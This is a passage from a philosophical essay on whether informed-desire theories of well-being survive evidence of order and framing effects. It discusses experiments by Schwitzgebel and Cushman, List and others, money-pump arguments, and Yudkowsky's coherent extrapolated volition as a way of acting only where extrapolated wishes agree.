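| Fudenberg and colleagues | Ordinary goods, selling price | 79 on average, over two results | 1.00 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | An unfamiliar good | 108 | 0.96 |
| Maniadis and colleagues | An unfamiliar experience | 116 | 1.29 |
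| Ioannidis and colleagues | Wine | 316 | 1.05 |

Numbers had an effect when people could have taken them for a hint about the price, but had no detectable effect in any of the experiments when people could see they were random. Even a social security number may have seemed like a hint, since about a third of the subjects in an earlier experiment had thought theirs was informative. Ioannidis and colleagues concluded that the effect comes from gullibility about information, not from a random number staying in people's minds.

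If they are right, anchoring is only a small problem for full-information theories. Someone who treats her social security number as evidence of a keyboard's value has made a factual mistake, and her informed self wouldn't make it. But only a few experiments have used numbers that were visibly random, and most of those results come from Fudenberg and colleagues. The explanation is also hard to apply to the disease problem, where both descriptions are true.

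### People who know about the effects

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared professional philosophers' judgements with those of two other groups and found order effects of similar size in all three. One might have expected order to affect the philosophers less, since they often discuss imaginary cases and worry about being consistent.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then tried to eliminate the effects. They recruited 1,418 people with graduate degrees, 497 of them in philosophy. Everyone judged a case in which someone flips a switch to divert a runaway boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. They also judged a case in which someone saves the five by either pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path or dropping a person into it through a trapdoor.

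People rated flipping the switch on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Their average rating was 3.2 if they judged it first and 4.2 if they had already judged the push or the drop. The order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. Among those who judged both the switch and the push, 24% rated them equally bad when the switch came first, and 45% did when the push came first.

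Philosophers were about as susceptible as the others, and the experiment was large enough to have detected even a fairly modest difference. Specialists in ethics did no better. Of these, 26% rated their two cases equally if the switch came first and 56% if it came second. The corresponding figures for the remaining philosophers were 42% and 52%. (The apparently larger effect among the specialists could be due to chance.)

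Schwitzgebel and Cushman also gave everyone versions of the disease problem, some of them about a nuclear accident. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the first problem they read described deaths, compared with 32% when it described lives saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%. Many of the philosophers knew about such effects, and some considered themselves experts on them, but neither of these groups of philosophers was less affected.

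Schwitzgebel and Cushman considered whether the experts might be responding rationally. The psychologist David Mandel had suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The two descriptions would then state different facts, and a well-informed person could reasonably respond differently to them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubted this explanation because the experts presumably knew that the numbers were meant to be exact. The same wording should also have had the same effect in the second problem, but it did not.

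Half of the participants received instructions to reflect on arguments on both sides and on other ways of describing the case, and they had to wait 15 seconds before each answer. They took about twice as long as the others to answer the boxcar problems. The instructions also changed their judgements, as they rated the two cases equally 39% of the time, compared with 54% for the others. But the order in which they read the cases affected their judgements no less than it affected the others'.

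Fifteen seconds, or even a couple of minutes, is very little reflection compared with what an informed self could do. The judgements were also mostly about what someone should do to strangers, not about what people want for themselves. So a defender can fairly say that the experiment did not test her view, but she can't cite philosophers as evidence that the effects disappear with training and knowledge of them.

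The answers to the second disease or nuclear problem seem more promising for her. By then everyone had seen both kinds of description, because the second problem always used the opposite one from the first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's regression results imply that about 60% chose the gamble in the second problem, whether it described deaths or lives saved, so at first sight the order of the descriptions made no difference to the second answers.

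But matching totals don't show that each person would have given the same answer whichever description they read first. Across all participants, about 82% chose the gamble when the first problem was about deaths, and about 39% did when it was about lives saved. Suppose that, in each order, half of the people repeated their first answer and the other half responded only to the wording in front of them. In both orders, about 60% would then choose the gamble in the second problem, which is the average of 82% and 39%. The totals would match even though many people would have answered differently if they had read the descriptions in the other order.

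Order could matter more if it changed people's principles, because these would affect their later choices. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers' support for this doctrine was 62% in one order and 46% in the other. In their 2015 experiment, the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though few participants were in the conditions closest to the original. The evidence that order changes judgements about particular cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes principles.

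Most people encounter opposing descriptions days or weeks apart. In *Dynamic Public Opinion*, Chong and Druckman (2010) gave people competing political messages over time. Most gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of earlier ones had faded, but people who formed opinions deliberately as they read gave more weight to earlier messages. Their follow-up experiment in *Counter-Framing Effects* also found that people motivated to form strong opinions tend to defend their first position against opposing messages.

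Careful readers were less likely to be swayed by the latest message (recency) but more likely to keep the opinion that the first one had given them (primacy). This is a problem for a theorist who hopes that thinking harder removes order effects. These readers resemble the professor in the earlier arithmetic, whose opinion could stop changing and still depend on where he began.

### Practice and second thoughts

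Experience may teach people more than a warning about bias does. *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (John List, 2003) reports an experiment at a sports card show. List gave each of 148 people one of two collectors' items of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. If owning an item had no effect on preferences, about half of the people should have swapped, however popular each item was. About 45% of professional dealers swapped, but only about 23% of ordinary visitors did.

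List tested whether dealers are simply people who never get attached to what they own, and concluded that experience itself played a significant part. His result is good evidence that practice can remove one effect of an arbitrary starting point, here the item a person happened to receive.

It is less clear whether the dealers discovered that they had never really cared more about the item in their hand, or whether they came to see collectors' items as stock after years of buying and selling. Someone who keeps a ticket stub because it is now hers isn't obviously making a mistake that trading would correct. The bliss machine raised the same question of when a process informs a person and when it changes her.

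Ioannidis and colleagues found another way markets can bring valuations together. The subjects stated a price for the wine, traded bottles in pairs or in groups of eight, and then stated a price again. The average distance between a person's price and the group's original average fell from €2.06 to €1.64. In the larger groups, people gave less weight to their first price.

Traders moved towards the prices of others in their group, so a trader would probably have moved towards a different price in another group. Ioannidis and colleagues noted that the traders may have been conforming, or using one another's offers to estimate the wine's shop price. If they were estimating, better information could bring all the groups' prices together, but if they were conforming, more trading could make each group agree more closely on its own price.

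Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules they wanted their choices between lotteries to satisfy. One rule was transitivity, which requires someone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* to prefer *x* to *z*. The same people then made choices, saw any that broke a rule they had accepted, and could revise the choices or their acceptance of the rule. Many revised their choices.

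Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball used a similar method in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* with about 600 Cornell students, who made hypothetical retirement investments. When the students reconsidered conflicting choices, they generally became more consistent and, on average, less averse to risk.

These two studies are the best experimental evidence for the defender, because people corrected their choices by standards they themselves accepted. The defender can therefore call the original choices mistakes without saying what was good for the students. The studies also give the defender a partial reply to the complaint that nothing counts as getting a desire wrong.

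But there is usually more than one way to become consistent, as with Francene's three cities. The Cornell students' average shift suggests that their revisions had some common direction. To show that the starting point stopped mattering, though, researchers would have to start similar people with different choices and find that they ended up making the same ones.

### Discovered or constructed preferences

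Economists and psychologists have long disagreed about what people are doing when they revise their choices. Charles Plott's (1996) discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have consistent underlying preferences but need practice and feedback to act on them. In his account, people's first choices in an unfamiliar task are impulsive and often biased, but with experience their choices come to reflect what they wanted all along.

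In *The Construction of Preference*, Paul Slovic (1995) argued that people often have no settled preference until someone asks for one, and that how they are asked affects which one they construct. His main evidence was preference reversal. When people are offered one bet with a high chance of a small prize and another with a low chance of a large prize, they often choose the first but then demand a higher price to sell the second. David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) tested whether this was a flaw in the experiments by running careful versions with real money, and the reversals persisted.

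List's results with dealers fit Plott's view, while Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results with philosophers fit Slovic's. It is harder to tell which view the studies of revision support, because both sides can expect people to become more consistent. Ariely and colleagues pointed out that a person who remembered all her earlier choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it. Her choices would seem to come from stable preferences even if she had made the first one arbitrarily and fitted the rest around it. The views differ instead on whether people who begin with different arbitrary choices eventually agree with each other.

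A full-information theorist doesn't need Plott to be right. Ada might have no preference between the convent and the trading floor until she learns about them, and then form the same preference whatever order she learned in. Her preference would be constructed, but there would still be one answer to what she would want. But if Plott is right about life choices as well as market trades, his view would explain why different routes lead to the same desires, whereas the theorist would need another explanation if Slovic is right.

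*Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticised economists for assuming that removing a person's errors would reveal consistent preferences. It argues that these economists picture a rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. But nobody has explained the psychology of this inner agent, or why it should have settled preferences.

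Infante and colleagues imagine a man called SuperReasoner, who has ordinary human feelings but no limits on his information, attention, reasoning or self-control. At a cafeteria counter with the cake at the front, he feels like having cake, though he knows he would have felt like having fruit if the fruit had been at the front. They ask what mistake he is making. The display has affected what he feels like eating, but he isn't misinformed about either food, he hasn't reasoned badly, and he isn't giving in to a temptation he wants to resist.

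SuperReasoner closely resembles the informed self in full-information theories, so the example applies to those theories almost unchanged. A full-information theorist could reply that cake and fruit are nearly a tie for him, and that the layout of a counter wouldn't change what he wants for his whole life. That seems likely, but it is less obvious that the order in which he tried two careers wouldn't change it, and the experiments on wine, noise and imaginary epidemics provide little evidence about that.

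### A direct test

None of these experiments involved anyone who was close to fully informed, and most took less than a couple of hours. The larger choices that make up a person's good might be more stable, because people think harder about them, or less stable, because each experience has more time to change the person. To find out, researchers would have to give similar people the same information in different ways.

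Medical students choosing between surgery and psychiatry would be suitable subjects. They face a real choice between two ways of spending a working life, and many have to try both anyway. Suppose that each student works in four placements, two in surgery (S) and two in psychiatry (P), in one of these orders, assigned at random:

| Order | Begins with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| S, P, P, S | Surgery | Surgery |
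| P, S, P, S | Psychiatry | Surgery |
| S, P, S, P | Surgery | Psychiatry |
| P, S, S, P | Psychiatry | Psychiatry |

These orders let the researchers separate the effect of going first from the effect of going last, which they couldn't do if students tried each specialty only once. The top two rows both end with surgery, so a difference between them would suggest that first impressions persist. The first and third rows both begin with surgery, so a difference between them would suggest a recency effect. Within each order, half of the students could read working hours described as hours on duty and half as evenings free, and everyone would later read both descriptions.

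The researchers should ask the students what they want after every placement, and again several months later, when any passing mood has worn off. They could offer a small bonus, such as a slightly better timetable, for choosing the other specialty, to tell near-ties from firm preferences. They could also tell each student what students who did the placements in a different order chose, and ask whether she wants to reconsider.

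If about half the students choose surgery overall, the researchers need roughly 390 students in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference, and about 1,560 in each for a five-point difference. If a small study found no difference, that would be only weak evidence that none exists.

A full-information theorist would say that four placements don't make anyone fully informed. But the trend over more placements could still support her view. Suppose the gap between two orders was 20 percentage points after everyone had tried both specialties once, and that it fell to 10, then 5, then 2.5 in longer versions of the study. This would be some evidence for Railton's "big 'if'", that the order of change doesn't matter in the end, and for Brandt's hope that repetition removes the effects of old accidents. If the gap instead fell to 15, then to 14, and stayed there, more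 of the same experience would probably not remove it.

Even a perfect match between the groups would not show that order made no difference to individual students, because no student can go through both orders from the same starting point. Suppose that 60% choose surgery in each order. Perhaps 60% of students would choose it in either order and the rest in neither. At the other extreme, 20% would choose it in both orders, 40% only in the first and 40% only in the second. The totals would be the same, but the choices of 80% of students would depend on the order.

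The researchers could narrow this range by learning more about the students beforehand. If they identified a group in which 95% chose surgery on each route, at most 10% of that group could have a choice that depended on the route. Predictions that accurate are most likely for students who were already sure what they wanted. For students torn between the two specialties, the experiment could hardly rule out an effect of the route, though it could establish one.

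## What to do when informed selves still disagree

Suppose that Ada is as torn as the undecided medical students, and that no amount of information would make her routes lead to the same ranking. Her informed selves on routes 1 to 4 rank trading (T), the convent (S) and motherhood (M) in the orders TSM, STM, MTS and TMS, and they all put bricks (B) last. A supervaluationist can tell her to avoid the bricks, but not which of the other three lives to choose, and she still has to choose one.

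### Letting the routes vote

If each route gets one vote, trading wins. It ranks first on two routes, while the convent and motherhood rank first on one each, and it beats either of them head to head by three routes to one.

But the result of a vote depends on how finely a theorist divides the routes. If she splits route 2 into four, according to which nun's diary Ada opens first, the convent beats trading by four routes to three.

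A theorist could give near-copies a single vote between them, but she would have to decide which routes count as near-copies. If routes that lead to the same ranking count, trading wins again. If routes that lead to the same favourite life count, routes 1 and 4 share a vote and the result is a tie.

| Way of counting | Votes for T | Votes for S | Votes for M | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four routes, one vote each | 2 | 1 | 1 | T |
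| Route 2 counted as four | 2 | 4 | 1 | S |
| One vote per ranking | 2 | 1 | 1 | T |
| One vote per favourite life | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |

The theorist might instead weight each route by how likely Ada would be to take it, but this would make Ada's good depend on accidents such as her address, which consulting an informed Ada was partly meant to avoid. If Ada grew up next door to a convent, for example, the routes that start there would count most. And if the theorist tells Ada to treat all the routes as equally likely, as though she were unsure which informed self to trust, the theorist is counting routes again.

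Ada could avoid counting routes by choosing the life whose lowest position on any route is highest. Trading never falls below second, while the convent and motherhood each come third on some route, so trading wins however many copies of route 2 there are. But the result of this rule depends on how many lives are being compared. Suppose Ada could join any of three nearly identical convents, and all her informed selves rank the three in the same order. On route 2, all three come ahead of trading, which drops to fourth. The best convent never falls below third, so it wins. A theorist who uses this rule to avoid deciding which routes count as the same must therefore decide which lives do.

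### Swapping down by permissible steps

A more cautious Ada might ignore the votes and refuse to swap one life for another only when every route favours the life she would be giving up. A series of swaps under this policy can leave her with a life that every one of her informed selves thinks worse than the one she started with, even though the policy sounds hard to object to.

Let T be the trading job at $150,000 a year, and let T+ be the same job after the raise to $155,000. Every informed Ada prefers T+ to T, but the one from route 2 would still choose the convent over either job. Suppose the actual Ada has an offer of T+ and arranges her swaps by letter before she begins any of these lives, so that no new experience changes her mind.

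| Swap | Routes in favour | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|
| T+ for S | 2 | Yes |
| S for T | 1, 3, 4 | Yes |
| T+ for T | None | No |

Ada gives up T+ for a place in the convent, then gives up the place for T. She has the same job as before for $5,000 a year less. Further rounds could reduce her pay to about $60,000, below which even route 1 would lead her to prefer the convent.

A supervaluationist can neatly explain what went wrong. The first swap was a mistake on routes 1, 3 and 4, and the second was a mistake on route 2. Ada made a mistake on every route, so it is true that she made one, although it isn't true of either swap that it was the mistake. Someone who thinks the convent and the trading job are on a par can't say this, because on that view neither swap was a mistake by itself, and so needs some other reason why Ada shouldn't make both.

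Philosophers who defend incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked, have suggested several ways to avoid ending with T. Ada could make a plan that binds her later choices. She sees in advance that she could end with T+, S or T, and that T is worse than T+ on every route, so she decides either to keep T+ or to enter the convent for good. When she is offered T, she turns it down because it isn't part of the plan. Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), called people who stick to their plans in this way resolute.

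Ada's plan never requires her to do what she now thinks worse, so it avoids the usual objection to resoluteness. That objection applies to someone who planned to leave a party at ten but finds at ten that he would much rather stay. Ada's original policy already allowed her to refuse T, because the convent isn't worse than T on every route. Her plan only determines which of two permissible things she does.

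Ada could also manage without a plan by remembering what she has turned down. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley suggested never choosing an option that one likes less than something one rejected earlier. Ada rejected T+ and likes T less, so under this policy she would refuse T.

This policy makes Ada's choice depend on her past in a way that some philosophers reject. Suppose another woman has the same informed preferences and the same place in the convent, but nobody ever offered her T+. She may accept T and Ada may not, though the same lives are open to both. Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), defends the principle that what it is rational to do depends only on what one can still bring about. The policy also needs an exception for bad luck. If the convent burns down and leaves Ada with only T and bricks, she should take T, whatever she once turned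 down.

The safest policy is for Ada to swap one life for another only when all her informed selves prefer the new life. Each swap is then an improvement by all their judgments, so no series of swaps can leave her worse off. But much then depends on where she starts. If her parents have enrolled her in the convent, she stays there, and if they have found her a trading job, she keeps it. She would look like the visitors at John List's sports card show, most of whom kept whichever item he had handed them. An economist watching her might conclude that she was irrationally attached to what she had, when she was only waiting for a reason that all her informed selves would accept.

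### Acting only where wishes agree

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a policy of this cautious kind for a very powerful AI acting on behalf of humankind. Yudkowsky began with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Yudkowsky said that Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this to everyone. The AI would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had done more of their growing up together.

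Yudkowsky expected some of these wishes to be unclear because of what he called spread and muddle. Spread is unpredictability or randomness in what a person would want. For example, someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can foresee. Ada's four routes are another example of spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person wouldn't want the banana once he had it but would complain indignantly if he didn't get it. Francene's circle of preferences about holidays is also a muddle.

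Yudkowsky's notion of spread covers ignorance as well as indeterminacy, because it includes results that are fixed but unknown or too hard to compute. He didn't need to separate the two, since an AI that can't tell what Fred would want should hold back whether or not there is a fact about it. But a theorist defining Ada's good must separate them, because only indeterminacy threatens the definition.

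A third quantity, distance, measures how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as she is now. Carlsmith gave an extreme example of his own. A vastly enlarged version of himself wants to fill the world with patterns of light flowing between tiny mirror-like machines, and the alternative is a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. The enlarged Carlsmith can tell him only that the patterns are kind of like happiness, and that the closest short answer to whether they are conscious is no.

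Yudkowsky wanted the AI to require less agreement before preventing something than before bringing it about, especially when spread, muddle or distance is large. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where people's future wishes depend on decisions they haven't made, the AI should keep their options open. If their wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

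An adviser who treated Ada this way would warn her firmly against bricks and say little about the other three lives. Supervaluation leads to the same advice. The added preference for keeping options open helps with small and reversible choices, but less with Ada's. If she waits until she is forty, she can no longer be a nun who entered at eighteen and may be too old to have six children, though trading may still be open to her. An AI can suspend itself when the wishes conflict, but whatever Ada does while she waits is part of her life.

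Yudkowsky also said that coherence is not decided by majority vote, since a strong and unmuddled preference among 10% of people might counter a slight and muddled one among 60%. Applying this to Ada's informed selves would avoid counting every route equally. But it would require a common measure of how strongly each self wants things, and the attempt to add up the scores of Ada at twenty and Ada at fifty failed because there was no such measure.

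Yudkowsky soon reconsidered the details. In the 2004 text itself, he wrote that it was already obsolete and that he had confused a procedure for asking people what they want with a pleasant world for them to live in. He moved his rules about coherence and influence from the procedure to the pleasant world, because a procedure that always required compromise might be impossible to improve. In an undated remark on LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he said "coherent" meant that the AI should act on the parts of a person's extrapolated wishes that cohere and should not try to decide the rest itself, and he denied that it meant the wishes must cohere.

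Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, presents it as far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky added that ordinary humans probably shouldn't try to build it at all. The note concerns a flaw that Thomas Cederborg found in one way of combining people's wishes, a parliament whose members negotiate knowing that, if talks fail, a randomly chosen member will decide everything.

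The flaw would affect a parliament of Ada's informed selves too. Suppose there are a hundred of them, and one has joined a cult and wants Ada to eat bricks. The other ninety-nine want the same life, which each of them values at 1, and each values the brick life at −100. If talks fail, there is a 1% chance of the brick life, so each of the ninety-nine expects 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. They would accept a life they value at 0 to avoid that gamble. The cultist can therefore demand nearly everything the others hoped for in exchange for giving up the bricks, and the worse the others think the brick life is, the more she can demand.

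Arbital also discusses how to help someone whose wishes are muddled. A man prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A friend could give him whatever he would pick if he saw all three at once, or whichever he would enjoy most, or she could let him choose and just make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. She could also work out what he would ask for once he understood that his preferences were circular, but if that varied wildly with how she explained it, she should go back to one of the other methods. This is sensible advice for choosing a pizza, and it shows that a friend can help without knowing any single answer to what he would want. But the methods might pick different toppings, and which method she uses matters more when he is choosing between whole lives.

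### How much disagreement is tolerable

The best argument for Carlsmith's tolerance of disagreement is that informed selves who disagree can still rule out bad options. He pointed out that people who can't agree on a voting procedure may still all reject one that would make everyone lose horribly. He also thought that, for practical purposes, a vague ideal might be better than judging everything from our present ignorance.

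This seems right about bricks, but few people need an informed self's help with a choice about bricks. Ada's four lives make six pairs. Her routes agree about the three pairs that include B and disagree about the other three, which are exactly the pairs she was unsure of to begin with. This may not be a coincidence. If information would settle a choice, people can often find enough of it to decide for themselves, so the choices that keep troubling them may well be those that no information settles.

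Unanimity is also fragile when there are many routes. Suppose that Ada prefers one life to another on 95% of routes. If four routes are picked at random, the chance that all four favour it is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. With a hundred routes, it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A strong tendency is therefore not enough to make a claim about her good true. The claim is secure only if something prevents any admissible route from going the other way, as Ada's inability to digest bricks presumably prevents any route from leading her to want to eat them. A theorist could require agreement on only 95% of routes, but she would then need a way to count them.

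A theorist could judge whether informed selves disagree too much by checking whether she can still explain the cases that made informed desires attractive, such as the cherry pie. If a man's informed selves disagreed even about that, there would be little reason to consult them. Arbital takes a similar view of extrapolated wishes. An AI should prevent a disaster that everyone would want to avoid, but let people choose their own pizza toppings. If the wishes disagree even about the disaster, someone has probably defined them wrongly.

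That is a reasonable response to a faulty definition, but it creates a problem for a theorist who wants informed desires to determine what is good. She would be rejecting the definition because it gave the wrong answers, so she must have some idea of the right answers that doesn't come from it. Theorists who treat their definition as a revision of ordinary thought, as Brandt and Railton did, can admit this more easily than theorists who claim to have found what makes things good.

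Ada loses nothing by deferring to her informed selves if she has no firm views of her own. If they agree, she gets the right answer, and if they don't, no answer seems worse than another. But if she is already devoted to the convent, she might give it up on the advice of an informed self from route 1 when the one from route 2 would have told her to stay.

### Going back to actual desires

Murphy avoids the disagreement by dropping the informed self. He reasoned that Sobel's and Rosati's arguments against fully informed selves would refute every desire theory if all such theories had to appeal to better information, but a desire theorist can deny that hers does. On Murphy's Simple theory, only the satisfaction of a person's actual desires contributes to her well-being, and the fact that she would lose a desire under some hypothetical conditions is no objection to it. Since the theory doesn't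 require anyone to become informed, it doesn't matter how many routes to full information there are.

The main task for such a theory is to deal with desires that rest on ignorance. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) discusses a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. Heathwood counts only basic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. He adds up the intensities of those that a life satisfies and subtracts the intensities of those it frustrates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the man's desire to quench his thirst has an intensity of 5 and that the resulting illness would frustrate desires with a total intensity of 20. Drinking comes to 5 − 20 = −15, and staying thirsty comes to −5 because it frustrates the desire to quench his thirst. Staying thirsty is therefore better for him by 10, and this result doesn't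 depend on what he would want if fully informed.

Heathwood accepts that quenching the thirst is good in itself. If the man were going to die a few minutes later, before he could fall ill, he would be better off having drunk. Drinking is bad for him all things considered, but only because it makes him ill. This argument is persuasive, and it also applies to the cherry pie example.

Heathwood also requires that a person still want the thing while she is getting it. Sidgwick thought we needed informed desires to deal with "Dead Sea apples", which turn to ashes once we have them. On Heathwood's theory, such things add nothing to a life because the person no longer wants them when she gets them. The same requirement seems to help with Sobel's pineapple. A person who has no wish for it now might want to keep tasting it once she tries it, and this new desire would count in favour of the life in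 which she does.

The remaining case is someone who wants a thing for its own sake only because he once believed something false. *Desires based on false beliefs* (2010), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, considers a man who wants Joe to suffer because he thinks Joe injured him. If he wants Joe to suffer only as a punishment for the injury, then he wouldn't get what he wants if an innocent Joe suffered, and the simple theory doesn't need to change. If he has come to want Joe to suffer even if Joe is innocent, his desire is a very strange one. But a desire theorist already has to accept strange desires, such as a wish to count blades of grass, and it is hard to see why it should matter that this one began with a mistake. Either way, the case gives a desire theorist little reason to switch to informed desires.

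The cost of the simple theory is that it has to accept some influences that most people would call brainwashing. Heathwood imagines a late-night advertisement that makes someone want a gadget for cutting hair with a vacuum cleaner. If he is still glad to have it when it arrives, and can afford it, Heathwood thinks that he really is better off, and that denying this would be paternalistic. This is easy to accept about a gadget. It is harder to accept about the cult that trains Ada to want bricks, if the desire is strong enough to outweigh everything that the bricks do to her. Heathwood sets aside a similar case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit offers to addict someone to a drug that gives no pleasure, so that he wakes every morning with an intense desire for an injection, which he can always satisfy. If we add up satisfied desires, enough mornings of this would make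 his life better than it was before. (Full-information theorists can try to exclude such influences, though they have had trouble saying on what ground.)

Ada doesn't get an easy answer about which life to choose either. On Heathwood's theory, the disagreement between routes is gone, and she would compare the total of satisfied desires in each life. But she would have a nun's desires in the convent and a trader's on the trading floor, so the comparison still needs a unit that applies to both. If she instead considers only what she wants today, her answer may depend on how someone words the question, as it did for the people who read about the epidemic.

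### Settling it by choosing

Carlsmith came to view informed selves differently after noticing that the idea that a person should do whatever she would do with full information is circular. Suppose Ada has all the facts and asks what she should do. The answer is whatever she would do in exactly this situation, but what she would do is try to do what she should. At some point she has to choose, and no further informed self can do it for her.

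The circle doesn't arise for every full-information theory. Carlsmith granted that desires may arise without anyone deciding to have them, so a theory like Sidgwick's, which is based on what Ada would desire, can avoid it. But if her informed desires conflict, as they do here, the question of what to do about the conflict returns.

Carlsmith concluded that such choices partly create a person's values, and that the view he had been examining should be closer to existentialism than its defenders usually admit. On his account, Ada can consult her informed selves as advisers, but she decides how much to defer to each and could reject them even if they all agreed. When a friend worried that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend would be free to refuse to become that person. Even Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that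 there was one grand theory to discover, and expected that we would have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision".

Chang sets out a more limited version of the idea in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013). She distinguishes the reasons that a person's options provide from those that the person creates by making a commitment. If the convent and the trading job are on a par, Ada's existing reasons don't favour either. By committing herself to the convent, she can make its life of prayer count for more in her own case. She then has more reason to enter the convent than to trade, but only because of her commitment. A coin toss would also have ended her hesitation, but without giving her a new reason.

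Commitment would also explain why Ada should refuse the last swap. Once she has committed herself to the convent, it is no longer on a par with T, so she has a reason to turn T down that doesn't depend on remembering T+. If she drifts into the convent without committing herself, she doesn't have that reason.

Chang's version avoids the worry that Ada could make anything good for her, including bricks, by committing to it. Commitments create decisive reasons only where the existing reasons have run out, and every informed Ada ranks bricks last. But this version requires the options to be on a par. If the comparison is merely vague, one of the two lives is already better for her, though there is no fact about which, and it is less clear that her existing reasons have run out.

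Carlsmith's version has no such limit. If Ada may reject what all her informed selves want, it is hard to say what would make her choice of ends wrong. She could still make mistakes about means, as Alfred did with his robot puppy. But it feels as if she could also choose wrongly between the convent and the trading floor, and many people first turned to informed desires to explain that feeling. Carlsmith admitted that he had no worked-out account of how a choice could be more than arbitrary if there is no standard for judging it, though he noted that people care about such choices, whereas they are indifferent when picking between two identical tins.

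Creating one's values doesn't remove the influence of chance either. Brandt's professor, who wants to stay at Harvard because the dinner with his colleagues came after the weekend in Los Angeles, could commit himself to Harvard because of that desire. If the weekend had come last, he would have committed himself to Los Angeles with equal conviction. Chang could reply that people commit themselves to spouses they met by accident, and that the accident doesn't make the commitment any less their own. The professor may accept that answer, but he would have to give up the hope that, by learning more, he could find out which city was right for him before he chose.
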